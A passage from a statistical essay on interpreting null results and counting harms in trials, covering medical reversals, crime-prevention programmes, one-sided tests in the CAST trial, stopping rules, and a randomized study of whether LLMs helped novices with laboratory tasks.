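| 90th | 3.01 | 85.3% | almost none | 14.7% | almost none |

Of 1,000 trials of harmful treatments at the median ratio, 131 would find significant harm, 3 would find a significant benefit and 866 would find nothing significant. So a harmful treatment is much more likely to look ineffective than beneficial. A median trial would need about eleven times as many patients to reach 80% power.

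In the 2023 analysis, van Zwet and colleagues estimated that 98% of significant results have the right sign. The share is only about two-thirds for trials at the 10th percentile of signal, but those trials rarely reach significance, so they contribute few of the significant results. Among the 71% of trials without a significant result, the estimate had the wrong sign 29% of the time. About a fifth of all the trials therefore had a non-significant estimate with the wrong sign, compared with fewer than one in a hundred that had a significant estimate with the wrong sign.

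We can't tell from this how many treatments are harmful. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn ignored the signs of the results, partly because the sign depends on which treatment a researcher subtracts from which. The 13% figure applies to a harmful treatment with the median ratio, but harmful treatments may have a different median. The figure also holds only if the trial measured the harmful outcome, and many trials do not.

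Low power also does not mean that researchers are missing large harms. Power depends on the ratio of the true effect to its standard error, which can be low because the trial is small or because the effect is small. Researchers who plan for 90% power make the trial large enough that the effect they hope for would equal 3.2 standard errors. If the median trial were planned this way, its true effect would be about a quarter of the hoped-for effect. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn attribute most of the low power to treatments that fell short of expectations, but add that recruitment problems and unexpected variation among patients may contribute.

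Interpreting a null result therefore requires knowing how large a harm the trial could have missed. If the treatment lowered the score by 2 points, trial A, with a standard error of 0.7, would have found significant harm about 82% of the time. Trial B, with a standard error of 3.0, would have found it about 10% of the time. So trial A's null result is much stronger evidence against a harm of that size than trial B's.

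### Why a null result may not refute an earlier success

In a typical medical reversal, a null result follows a positive trial, and low power also makes that null result weaker evidence against the earlier trial. Van Zwet and colleagues calculated how often an exact repeat of a trial, with the same number of patients and the same true effect, would be significant in the same direction. The figure was 37% if the first p-value was between 0.01 and 0.05, and 58% if it was between 0.001 and 0.005. Most repeats of a barely significant trial would therefore come out null, even though the first trial had the right direction about 95% of the time.

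A weak trial reaches significance only when chance inflates its estimate. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn found that a significant result at the median signal-to-noise ratio overstates the true effect by a factor of 2.9 on average. This applies to harms too, so the first significant report of a harm from a small trial probably gets the direction right but overstates the size.

The trials behind medical reversals are often much larger than the studies they contradict. When they are, as with the CRASH trial of steroids for head injury, the earlier result can't be defended by arguing that the later trial was too small to detect a benefit. That argument is stronger when a small or mid-sized trial fails to confirm an earlier one and its confidence interval still includes the benefit the earlier trial found.

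### Sign agreement in published results

The Cochrane figures come from a collection with relatively little publication bias, the tendency of significant results to be published more often than others. Readers of medical journals mostly see results more heavily selected for significance. In the draft paper *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied 326,060 results from the abstracts of medical papers published between 2000 and 2018. Few of those results were non-significant, which suggests that many non-significant results never reached an abstract.

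To account for missing results, Chen and colleagues used only reported results with an absolute z-statistic of at least 2.1. They assumed that above this threshold the chance of publication no longer depends on the strength of the result, and inferred the distribution that would have produced the results they used. Under their weakest assumptions, a significant result was between 7 and 25 times as likely to appear in an abstract as a non-significant one. Under stronger assumptions about the shape of the distribution, between 37% and 55% of the results had power below 10%, the level at which Gelman and Carlin began to worry that a significant estimate might have the wrong sign.

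The signs were still fairly reliable. For results that only just reached significance, the estimated probability that the true effect had the same sign was above 80%, even at the lower end of the interval, again under the stronger assumptions. Chen and colleagues also analyzed a trial in which a treatment to clear resistant bacteria from the body reduced the hazard of infection by 30%, with a p-value of 0.03. They estimated a 90.7% to 97.5% probability that the treatment truly reduced infections, compared with 98.7% under a flat prior. They also estimated that an exact repeat of the trial would be significant in the same direction only about a third of the time.

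The reliability of an estimated effect's sign also varies between fields. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (van Zwet and Gelman, 2020) compared 178 late-stage, placebo-controlled drug trials with 86 studies from a project that repeated published psychology experiments. For a result exactly at the threshold of significance, the probability of a wrong sign was about 3% for the drug trials and 9% for the psychology studies. A flat prior would give 2.5% for both. Psychology studies tend to have weaker signals than late-stage drug trials, which tend to be large and expensive. A barely significant result is therefore less reliable evidence of an effect's direction in a field with small effects and small studies than in late-stage drug trials.

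### Is a true effect ever exactly zero?

All these calculations leave out treatments that have no effect, and statisticians disagree about whether such treatments exist. Gelman and Tuerlinckx objected to ordinary significance tests because the tests start by assuming the effect is exactly zero, which they thought made no sense in many applications. A drug that enters the bloodstream, or a lesson that takes up an hour of a child's day, will probably change the average outcome at least minutely. On this view, every intervention either helps or harms, and a significance test only shows whether the trial was large enough for researchers to tell which.

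Replication Index's *Gelman's Type-S Error* (2026) defends significance tests. It points out that researchers often do not know the direction of an effect before they collect data, so they learn something new from a test that establishes it, even if no effect is exactly zero. The post concedes that this is not a full defence, because researchers can still ignore an effect's size or importance.

An intervention that never reaches the people it is meant to affect could plausibly have an effect of exactly zero. A trial cannot prove that an effect is exactly zero, or that exact zeros never occur, because every confidence interval has some width and any interval that includes zero also includes other values.

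Chen and colleagues note that if some effects were exactly zero, most of their estimates would hardly change, but the meaning of sign agreement would change. A true effect of zero has no sign, so a significant result for such a treatment can't have the correct sign. If many treatments truly did nothing, the share of significant results that correctly identify a benefit or a harm would be lower than their estimates suggest.

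Whether an effect can be exactly zero matters much less for decisions. If no effect is exactly zero, a null treatment is one whose effect is too small to matter, which is what an equivalence test already shows. What counts as too small depends on how many people receive the treatment. If the difference of half a percentage point in COURAGE were real, it would mean 5,000 extra deaths and heart attacks for every million patients given stents. A health service would take that risk into account, even though an individual patient might reasonably ignore it.

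### A null result on AI and laboratory skills

A recent AI safety trial has a null result that is easy to overinterpret. Biosecurity researchers worry that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind AI chatbots, could help untrained people acquire dangerous laboratory skills. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either LLMs and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete harmless tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

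The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The LLM group's rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Here the AI would harm society by helping people do these tasks, so a true null would be good news, and the serious mistake would be to treat an inconclusive result as a true null.

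How much the trial rules out depends on whether we measure the difference in percentage points or as a ratio. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them, a gain of 21.6 points. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% without LLMs and 27% with them, a gain of 15 points. A rough 95% interval for the true difference, calculated from the counts, runs from 10 points lower with LLMs to 7 points higher. Gains as large as those planned for or predicted are therefore very unlikely, at least for these tasks and models.

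But both the plan and the forecast also implied that LLMs would roughly double the completion rate, and the trial does not rule out a doubling. So few people in either group succeeded that even a large relative gain would have added only a handful of successes. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds.

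The test was also one-sided. Hong and colleagues registered in advance that they would test only whether LLMs improved performance, so even a strong negative effect could not have produced a significant result. Such an effect was conceivable, because the models frequently gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. The interval also includes it, since a value of 0.24 would mean that LLMs cut the completion rate by about three-quarters.

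The researchers also fitted a model that combined the results of all five laboratory tasks, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that LLMs multiply the success rate on a "typical" task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some improvement. (The upper limit matches that of the main result by coincidence.) For the core sequence alone, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. These are the researchers' best estimates, but they depend on a model chosen after the trial, and neither interval rules out a modest reduction in success.

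Other results also favour the LLM group. It had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with LLMs and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. However, that comparison excludes people who dropped out, and the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks. LLMs probably helped a little with some steps, but their effect on finishing the whole sequence is still unknown.

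Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 LLMs "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures. This is a reasonable description of the difference in percentage points, but it is too strong as a claim about the ratio. The ratio matters more if many people might attempt such work, because doubling a low success rate doubles the number who succeed. The researchers also note that biosecurity specialists have not agreed on how much help to a novice would be meaningful. Without that figure, nobody can set a margin for an equivalence test or say whether this null result is informative.

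The participants used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4, and the researchers warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. A repeat with current systems would also need to be considerably larger, with about 350 people in each group, to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% with the same one-sided test.

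## How often do tested interventions do harm?

The probability that an intervention is harmful when its trial result is unclear depends partly on how often interventions of that kind do harm. The harm rate is the share of tested interventions for which researchers found statistically significant harm on the outcome they measured. This rate can't be calculated from most published tallies, because they only sort interventions into those that worked and those that didn't. One of the few exceptions comes from criminology.

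### Twenty-two harms in 645 effects

The criminologist Joan McCord complained in 2003 that evaluators of crime prevention asked only whether a programme worked, and not whether it made things worse. In *When crime prevention harms*, Welsh and Rocque (2014) counted the harmful programmes in 15 systematic reviews from the Campbell Collaboration, which does for social policy roughly what Cochrane does for medicine. The reviews covered 574 studies of programmes aimed at individuals, from parent training to boot camps, and each study compared people in a programme with a control group. Welsh and Rocque called an effect harmful if the people in the programme did significantly worse on a measure of offending. When a study had several follow-ups, they used the latest result.

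The studies supplied 645 effects, of which 232 (36.0%) were desirable, 391 (60.6%) were null and 22 (3.4%) were harmful. Medical reversal surveys combine null and harmful results, and by that method 64% of these effects would count as failures. Only about one in 19 of those failures was a significant harm. Welsh and Rocque divide by the number of studies rather than the number of effects, which gives a harm rate of 3.8%.

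| Type of programme | Effects | Desirable | Null | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug courts | 154 | 71 | 78 | 5 |
| Boot camps | 43 | 4 | 34 | 5 |
| Drug treatment in prison | 55 | 27 | 24 | 4 |
| Scared Straight | 7 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Second responders (follow-up visits after domestic violence calls) | 15 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Custodial against non-custodial sentences | 27 | 11 | 14 | 2 |
| Anti-bullying programmes in schools | 82 | 34 | 47 | 1 |
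| Court-ordered treatment for domestic violence | 11 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Seven other types, including mentoring and cognitive-behavioural therapy | 251 | 83 | 168 | 0 |

Boot camps and Scared Straight account for 7 of the 22 harms but only 50 of the 645 effects. Their harm rate is 14%, compared with 2.5% for the other interventions. The overall average of 3.4% therefore understates the risk of harm from a new boot camp and probably overstates it for a mentoring scheme.

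Scared Straight programmes took teenagers into prisons, where inmates confronted them with graphic accounts of life inside. The Campbell reviewers pooled seven studies and found that the programme increased offending overall. In all seven, the teenagers who went did worse than those who stayed away. If the visits had no effect, the chance of all seven pointing that way would be 1 in 128. Yet five of the seven results were null, so someone who tallied the studies one by one might conclude that the visits mostly did nothing. Welsh and Rocque think the idea itself was unsound. They cite a suggestion by James Finckenauer, who evaluated the New Jersey version, that some boys took the intimidation as a challenge to prove they were not scared.

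### How many of the 22 are real?

Chance alone could explain nearly half of the 22 harms. Suppose that every null result came from a programme with no effect. A test at the 5% level would still find a significant effect in 5% of such programmes, half of them in each direction. The 391 null results would then be 95% of about 412 programmes with no effect, and 2.5% of the 412, or about 10, would look significantly harmful by chance.

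Luck is unlikely to explain all of the harmful results. If luck alone produced 10 harms on average, it would produce 22 or more about one time in a thousand. Without boot camps and Scared Straight, the same calculation gives about 9 expected harms against 15 observed, and luck would produce at least that many about one time in 20. This comparison slightly understates the evidence of harm from the remaining types, because those two were singled out only for their bad results. Even so, the evidence of real harm is much stronger for these two than for the other 13 types combined.

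The figure of 10 is uncertain. It is too high if many of the null programmes had small benefits, because a programme that helps slightly is less likely than one that does nothing to produce a significant harmful result by chance. Bias in the studies would make it too low. Only three of the 22 harmful results came from randomized experiments, two of them on Scared Straight and one on an anti-bullying programme in Texas. In the other 19 studies, the programme group may have differed from the comparison group from the start. For example, if a court sent its riskiest offenders to a programme, they might reoffend more often than the comparison group even if the programme had no effect.

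Low power has the opposite effect, since it hides real harms among the null results. Let Z be the number of programme effects that are truly zero, H the number that are truly harmful, and p the power of a study to detect a harmful one. If we ignore small benefits among the nulls, then:

0.025Z + pH = 22 (significant harms)

0.95Z + (1 − p)H = 391 (null results)

With 80% power, H is about 15, or 2% of the 645 effects. With 40% power it is about 30 (5%), and with 13% power, the figure for the median Cochrane trial, it is about 110 (17%). The Cochrane figure comes from medicine and may not apply to studies of crime. But an observed harm rate of 3.4% is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 17%, and at the higher rates, most of the harms would be small or studied in few people.

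Welsh and Rocque do not equate one harmful result with a harmful programme. Ten of the 22 studies had null or positive results on other outcomes. Drug courts reduced reoffending by 12% on average across the 154 studies, so Welsh and Rocque attribute the five harmful results to poor implementation, though they concede that the original studies gave little detail about implementation. They also say they cannot rule out sampling error where only a small share of results are harmful. By the calculation above, chance would account for two of the five harmful drug court results.

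In some studies of juvenile boot camps, the comparison group received more drug counselling and schooling than the boys in the camps, who spent the time on physical exercise. Even if the boys in those camps did worse than the comparison group, they may not have done worse than they would have with no programme at all.

Other choices lowered the count. McCord's best-known case, a mentoring and counselling project for boys called the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, is missing because none of the 15 reviews included it. Welsh and Rocque also left out a Montréal programme. Mothers of its participants rated them as more delinquent three years later, but longer follow-ups no longer showed the harm. Looking beyond journals, however, raised the count, since 15 of the 22 harmful results came from dissertations and unpublished government reports.

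Stevenson (2023), in *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World*, summarizes a survey of 122 randomized trials in criminal justice, each with at least 100 participants. Twenty-nine (24%) found a significant benefit, a lower share than Welsh and Rocque's 36%. The estimate pointed in the desired direction in 77 trials (63%) and was zero or pointed towards more crime in the other 45. Stevenson does not report how many of those 45 estimates were significant, so the harm rate for randomized trials alone remains unknown.

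Stevenson acknowledges that many of these trials were probably too small, but argues that they are still informative as a group. If the interventions typically had an effect just large enough for policymakers to care about, and the trials had only a 40% chance of detecting it, then at least 40% of the trials should have found a significant benefit. Only 24% did, which suggests that the typical effect was smaller. This conclusion is about the typical intervention, and would hardly change if a minority of the interventions were harmful.

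### New treatments against old ones

Medical researchers have done more to separate kinds of null result. Dent and Raftery (2011), in *Treatment success in pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, classified the results of 51 trials funded by the British government's Health Technology Assessment programme. The programme publishes every trial it funds, including those with unwelcome results. For each of 85 comparisons between a new treatment and a control, Dent and Raftery checked the confidence interval against the smallest difference the trial was designed to detect.

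The new treatment was significantly better in 16 comparisons (19%) and significantly worse in 4 (5%). The other 65 were null. Of these, 19 were informative and 20 were inconclusive. Another 15 ruled out an important harm but not an important benefit, and for the remaining 11 the reverse was true.

One of those 11 compared short-term counselling for depression with ordinary care from a family doctor. The designers wanted to detect an improvement of 3.5 points on a depression questionnaire. After a year, patients who had counselling scored 1.2 points worse than the others, with an interval from 1.6 points better to 3.9 points worse. The trial therefore ruled out the hoped-for benefit but not a harm of the same size. Altogether, 31 of the 65 null results could not rule out a harm large enough to matter.

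The oncologist Benjamin Djulbegovic and colleagues had devised this classification for trials funded by America's National Cancer Institute. The new treatment was significantly better in 27% of 654 comparisons and significantly worse in 7%. Only 12 of the 433 null results were informative, and 337 did not rule out an important harm. Null results from the British trials were much more often informative, but the two sets of results are not strictly comparable because Djulbegovic's team used one fixed margin for every trial, a change of about 20% in the risk, odds or hazard.

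"Worse" here means worse than the control, which was another active treatment in 72 of the 85 British comparisons. These figures therefore show how often switching to a new treatment would be a mistake, but give little evidence of how often patients would have been better off with no treatment.

A far larger share of treatments do worse if we also count differences that are not statistically significant. *New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) combined four series of publicly funded trials, totaling 743 trials and 297,744 patients. It concludes that slightly more than half of new treatments prove better than established ones and slightly less than half prove worse. On average the new treatments were only a little better, with a 5% lower hazard of death.

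They argue that ethical research should produce an almost even split. Doctors may randomize patients only when they are unsure which treatment is better, and they would seldom be unsure if new treatments nearly always won. The sample is less than 1% of all randomized trials and leaves out those with commercial sponsors. They cite an earlier analysis of published trials, in which new treatments did better in 74% of trials with commercial sponsors and 56% of those with government or non-profit sponsors.

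"Slightly less than half" and "5%" are compatible because they measure different things. In the British trials, the estimate favoured the new treatment in 61% of comparisons, so up to 39% went against it, but only 5% of comparisons went against it by more than chance would easily explain.

A third kind of count concerns side effects. *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective* (Howick, Koletsi and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,567 interventions from a random sample of Cochrane reviews, all compared with a placebo, no treatment or usual care. Only 87 (5.6%) had a significant benefit that was backed by high-quality evidence and convinced the reviewers. The reviews measured harms for 577 of the interventions and found a significant harm for 127, which is 22% of those 577 and 8% of all 1,567.

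A drug that causes nausea may also save lives, so neither percentage is a rate of net harm. For most of the other 94%, the evidence was of moderate quality or worse, which does not mean the interventions failed. Reviewers had no figures on harm for nearly two-thirds of the interventions, so the 8% is probably an undercount of significant side effects.

### Schools, jobs, aid and websites

Outside medicine and crime, researchers have mostly counted successes. *Is it fair to say that most social programmes don't work?*, a 2017 article by the social-impact careers organisation 80,000 Hours, contains much of the available evidence. It draws on a survey by the Arnold Foundation, an American charity, of randomized trials large enough to detect a meaningful effect. Of 90 educational interventions in trials commissioned by the US Institute of Education Sciences, about 90% had "weak or no positive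 effects". The share was about 75% for employment and training programmes tested for the Department of Labor. We can't calculate a harm rate from these figures, because "weak or no positive effects" covers small benefits, no benefit and harm.

The Education Endowment Foundation, a British charity, pools evidence on types of teaching intervention and rates each type by the average number of months of progress that pupils gain. Of the 31 types it had covered by June 2017, 19 had at least a moderate positive effect and two had a negative one. These ratings are not directly comparable with the American record, which looks far worse, because a type can have a positive average effect even if many projects within it fail. Drug courts, for example, help on average, although half the results were null and a few were harmful. 80,000 Hours also suspects that publication bias and a preference for studying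 promising ideas inflate the British ratings.

In international development, the share of null results depends heavily on whether one counts individual trials or types of intervention. The economist Eva Vivalt, who founded the research organisation AidGrade, told 80,000 Hours that 60–70% of individual trial results in her database were not significant. When she combined the trials of each type of intervention, such as bed nets or deworming, 70–80% of the types had a significant benefit on at least one outcome. Some of those benefits will be due to chance, because each type had many outcomes. Restricting the analysis to outcomes measured in at least three papers brought the share of null results back to 60–70%. These were quick estimates, and they do not separate significant benefits from significant harms.

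Some school trials have found harms. MYRIAD, a British trial of mindfulness lessons with 8,376 pupils, found no benefit on any of its main outcomes. *Early interventions for self-harm among children and young people*, a 2026 review, reports that pupils who had the lessons did marginally worse on five secondary measures, including teacher-rated hyperactivity and emotional symptoms. *Development of a framework of potential adverse effects of interventions* (2025) reports that some academic outcomes got worse in another British trial, of a school improvement programme called Achievement for All. A tally based on main outcomes would count MYRIAD as null and Achievement for All as harmful.

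Recent researchers have worked more on how to record such harms than on how often they happen. In *Recommendations on recording harms in randomised controlled trials of behaviour change interventions* (2024), Papaioannou, Hamer-Kiwacz and colleagues warn that trials of behaviour change can miss important harms because they borrow their recording methods from drug trials. As far as its authors know, *Do studies of interventions to improve laypeople’s critical thinking about health choices* (2026) is the first systematic review of whether researchers looked for adverse effects of any group of educational interventions.

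Software companies run far more experiments than governments, usually by randomly showing users one of two versions of a product. The Arnold Foundation's survey mentions 13,000 such tests by Google and Microsoft, of which 80–90% reportedly found no significant effect. It doesn't split the remaining 10–20% into improvements and harms. If the null results all came from changes with no effect, and the tests used the usual 5% significance threshold, false alarms would make up 4–5% of all tests. Between a fifth and nearly half of the significant results, in either direction, would then be due to chance.

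The share of null results also depends on the number of users in each test. Suppose a change to a website has a true effect equal to half the standard error of the test. About 8% of such tests would be significant. With 16 times as many users, the standard error would be a quarter as large, and 52% of tests of the same change would be significant. Two companies with equally good ideas could therefore report very different shares of null results, and the one with more users would find more improvements and more harms. Differences in sample size affect comparisons between fields in the same way.

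In the table below, an empty cell means that the source does not separate that result from the others.

| Field and source | What the percentages refer to | Benefit | Null | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime prevention (Welsh and Rocque) | 645 effects from controlled studies | 36% | 61% | 3% |
| Criminal justice (Stevenson) | 122 randomized trials | 24% | | |
| British medical trials (Dent and Raftery) | 85 comparisons of a new treatment with a control | 19% | 76% | 5% |
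| American cancer trials (Dent and Raftery) | 654 comparisons of a new treatment with a control | 27% | 66% | 7% |
| American education (80,000 Hours) | 90 interventions in randomized trials; weak benefits excluded | about 10% | | |
| British education (80,000 Hours) | 31 types of intervention, by average effect rather than significance | 61% (at least moderate) | 32% (less than moderate) | 6% |
| American job training (80,000 Hours) | Interventions in randomized trials since 1992; weak benefits excluded | about 25% | | |
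| International development (80,000 Hours) | Individual trial results, all outcomes | | 60–70% | |
| Online products (80,000 Hours) | 13,000 experiments | | 80–90% | |

The four figures in the last column lie between 3% and 7%. They probably agree partly by coincidence, since one is about crime, two compare new treatments mainly with older ones, and the fourth ignores statistical significance. Chance also keeps such figures above zero, because 2.5% of tests would show a significant harm even in a field where nothing had any effect.

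### Rossi's iron law

Peter Rossi (1987), an American sociologist who spent decades evaluating social programmes, gave the best-known statement of the idea that they usually achieve nothing. In his essay *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules*, he proposed that "the expected value of any net impact assessment" of a large social programme is zero. He added a "stainless steel law", that the better the design of the evaluation, the more likely it is to find no effect. He reasoned that evaluators using weak designs mistake people who were going to improve anyway for people the programme helped.

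The evidence suggests that interventions have a small positive effect on average, which counts against a literal reading of the iron law, that the average effect is zero. An average of zero would require equally large harms to offset the successes. In Welsh and Rocque's count, significant benefits outnumber significant harms by more than ten to one, or by about 18 to one if we subtract ten of each as chance findings. The estimate was in the intended direction in 77 of Stevenson's 122 trials, when an even split would be 61. Vivalt's average effect in development was about a tenth of a standard deviation. Missing studies may have inflated all of these figures somewhat.

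Rossi's own explanation of the law is closer to the second meaning, that the best guess about any single programme is that an evaluation will find no effect. In that sense the law has held up well. Wherever the table reports null results, they are the most common outcome, except for the British teaching interventions. According to Vital City's *When ‘Can’t Miss’ Programs Fail*, a review of the ten most recent randomized trials of large American federal programmes found weak or no positive effects in nine.

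Rossi called his laws "slightly overdrawn" and listed exceptions, including old age pensions, federally funded family planning clinics and a police experiment in Minneapolis. In that experiment, men arrested after a domestic assault were less likely to reoffend over the next six months than men whom officers only advised or sent away. The federal government later paid for six repeats. As Stevenson recounts, only one found a significant benefit, and by then the first result had helped justify mandatory arrest laws across the country.

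Rossi mentioned harm in only one sentence, noting that "a few evaluations" had shown effects in the wrong direction, which matches the later counts. His law is therefore a claim of futility, in Hirschman's terms, and does not support critics who say that social programmes generally backfire.

### Do 1–10% of projects have negative effects?

80,000 Hours concluded from the evidence it gathered that more than 80% of individual projects don't "work" in large enough trials, meaning that they don't deliver a reasonable effect for their cost. It added that "perhaps 1–10% have negative effects". The article doesn't show how it arrived at that range, and its only count of harm is the two British teaching interventions out of 31, so the range is best read as an informed guess.

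The guessed range is a good one for the rate of statistically significant harms, because it contains all the rates in the table. It is less reliable for the share of projects that truly leave people worse off. If the studies had low power, the crime figures alone would be consistent with a true share of 17%.

The range would also be too low if it had to account for what programmes cost. The Vital City article, whose author has run large trials and worked as a federal budget official, proposes that trials of social programmes should almost always include a third group that receives the programme's cost per person in cash. He thinks there is a good chance that the cash will often do more good than the best programme anyone can design. Measured against that group, many programmes that now count as null would count as harmful, although their participants would be no worse off than they are today.

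The range may not apply to projects that nobody has tested. Vivalt estimates that only 1–2% of programmes go through a randomized trial. 80,000 Hours expects the rest to be worse, because researchers prefer to study promising ideas. Rossi's "zinc law" implies the opposite. He observed that officials order an evaluation when they have doubts about a programme, and that nobody had rigorously evaluated the American old age pension because everyone could see that it raised retired people's incomes. Both kinds of selection surely occur, but no one has measured which is stronger.

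Another selection effect is that the interventions most likely to do serious harm are the least likely to enter a randomized trial. Stevenson points out that a trial is likely to be considered unethical if it would make participants appreciably worse off, and that trials can seldom test laws or other large changes, because no two otherwise identical groups live under different laws. The harm rates above come mostly from limited programmes that somebody expected to help and that researchers were monitoring, so the rate among large or reckless interventions could be much higher.

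## Why does harm get recorded as no effect?

Harm rates include only the harms that researchers detected and reported. A treatment can injure people and still be recorded as a null result because of how researchers designed the trial, when they stopped it, what they measured, what they published or how they averaged the results.

### A trial designed to find only benefit

After a heart attack, people with many extra heartbeats from the left ventricle are about four times as likely to die as those without them. The drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppressed these beats very effectively. During the 1980s doctors began prescribing encainide and flecainide for irregular heartbeats, in the widespread belief that reducing them would prevent deaths. No earlier trial had shown that the drugs did so, as DeMets and Friedman recount in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia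 Suppression Trial*.

The investigators in that trial, known as CAST, planned to test the belief on 4,400 patients with few or no symptoms. Every patient first took one or more of the drugs. Only those whose irregular beats fell by at least 80% went on to the main comparison, in which they received either the drug that had worked for them or a placebo. The investigators chose a one-sided test, which can detect benefit but not harm, because showing harm was not the trial's main objective and they thought a monitoring board would be unlikely to let a trial run long enough to prove it.

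Before enrolment began, the board asked for stronger evidence of benefit than the plan required and added a boundary for harm, though its members did not expect to need one. In April 1989, with only 15% of the expected events recorded, the board stopped encainide and flecainide because the results had crossed that boundary. The *Preliminary report* (1989) lists 56 deaths among the 730 patients on these two drugs (7.7%) and 22 among the 725 on placebo (3.0%).

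Once all the data were in, there were 63 deaths and resuscitated cardiac arrests among the 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among the 743 on placebo. That is about one extra death or arrest for every 21 people treated, within about ten months on average. All of these patients had responded to the drugs as their doctors had hoped.

In a one-sided test for benefit, researchers need a difference of only 1.645 standard errors, instead of the usual 1.96, but the difference must favor the treatment. A result that favors the control can't be significant, however extreme. The last row of the table is roughly the final CAST result.

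| Result, in standard errors | One-sided test of benefit | Two-sided test |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 towards benefit | Benefit (p = 0.006) | Benefit (p = 0.012) |
| 1.8 towards benefit | Benefit (p = 0.036) | Not significant (p = 0.072) |
| 0 | Not significant (p = 0.50) | Not significant (p = 1.00) |
| 1.8 towards harm | Not significant (p = 0.96) | Not significant (p = 0.072) |
| 4.0 towards harm | Not significant (p = 0.99997) | Harm (p = 0.00006) |

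Under the original plan, CAST's formal verdict would have been "no significant benefit", the same as for a trial with equal numbers of deaths in both groups. The death counts would still have shown the harm, but a reviewer who copied only the verdict into a database would have left it out.

Some researchers defend one-sided tests. *How do you design randomised trials for smaller populations?* argues that harm and no effect lead to the same decision, which is not to use the new treatment. *A randomized, controlled, prospective trial to evaluate the haemostatic effect of Lyostypt* gives this reason for its one-sided comparison of two products that stop bleeding from stitched arteries. Surgeons would keep using the standard product whether the new one was worse or no different. *The Alternative Hypothesis*, published in 1989, the year the CAST board stopped the two drugs, concludes that trials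 meant to confirm a drug's efficacy should always be one-sided.

This is a good argument for a product nobody uses yet, but doctors were already prescribing encainide and flecainide, so in CAST a null result and a finding of harm called for different responses. After a null result, doctors could have phased the drugs out gradually. After the finding of harm, the sponsor and the board immediately notified regulators in the United States, Canada and Sweden and quickly alerted the public, because many patients outside the trial were taking the same drugs.

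DeMets, Pocock and Julian (1999), in *The agonising negative trend in monitoring of clinical trials*, conclude that trials should always be two-sided, because results in the wrong direction are common enough to plan for. They add that researchers may still require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. *Determining the power of a 1-sided z-test* gives another defence of one-sided tests, arguing that a two-sided test makes little sense when theory strongly suggests the direction of an effect. However, most cardiologists were convinced by the theory behind CAST, which turned out to be wrong.

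The choice of comparator can also hide harm. If researchers had compared encainide with flecainide, they might have found no difference, because both drugs increased deaths. *Introduction to Case Studies Showing Harmful Effects of the Intervention* presents nine trials that found evidence of harm, eight of which used a placebo. In the ninth, patients on the blood-pressure drug doxazosin developed heart failure twice as often as patients on an older diuretic. The two drugs lowered blood pressure by similar amounts, which suggests that doxazosin itself did harm, but the trial had no placebo group to test this directly.

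### Stopping before the sign is settled

Monitoring boards look at a trial's results several times before it ends, and each look adds another chance of finding a significant difference by luck. With five looks at the usual 5% threshold, the false-alarm rate rises to about 14%. Boards therefore use stricter thresholds. One widely used kind, according to DeMets and colleagues, requires extreme results at first and is close to the usual threshold by the end.

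A board can stop the trial for benefit if the results cross the upper boundary and for harm if they cross the lower one, and the two boundaries need not be equally strict. In a trial of the beta-blocker metoprolol for heart failure, stopping early for benefit required a difference of 3.5 standard errors, while stopping for harm required 2.6 at first and 2.3 by the end. The board required less evidence to stop for harm because doctors had feared that beta-blockers were dangerous for these patients. The results crossed the boundary for benefit halfway through the trial.

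Boards also stop trials for futility, when the treatment has little chance left of showing a benefit. Statisticians judge this by calculating the conditional power, the probability that the trial will end with a significant benefit given the results so far.

Suppose researchers plan a trial with 90% power to detect a 10-point gain in patients' daily functioning. Halfway through, patients on the treatment score 4.4 points lower than the others, a difference of one standard error. Even if the treatment truly raised scores by 10 points, the chance of ending with a significant benefit would now be only about 7%, so the monitoring board stops the trial. The 95% interval at that point runs from 12.9 points worse to 4.2 points better. It excludes the 10-point benefit the researchers hoped for but not a 10-point harm, and the trial will probably be recorded as a null result.

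Finishing the trial might not have shown whether the treatment was harmful either. If the treatment truly lowered scores by 4.4 points, the completed trial would have had only about a 22% chance of finding statistically significant harm. A board that continues a trial to establish harm is asking patients to keep taking a treatment that probably won't help them, even though the result may still be inconclusive.

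The CONSENSUS-II trial tested an early dose of enalapril, a blood-pressure drug, in 6,090 people who had just had a heart attack. After six months, 11.0% of the enalapril group had died, compared with 10.2% of the placebo group (p = 0.26). Deaths from worsening heart failure were also somewhat more common with enalapril (4.3% against 3.4%, p = 0.06). The trial's board stopped it early because they could rule out a benefit and doctors did not routinely use the treatment, which left open whether enalapril given this way was useless or harmful.

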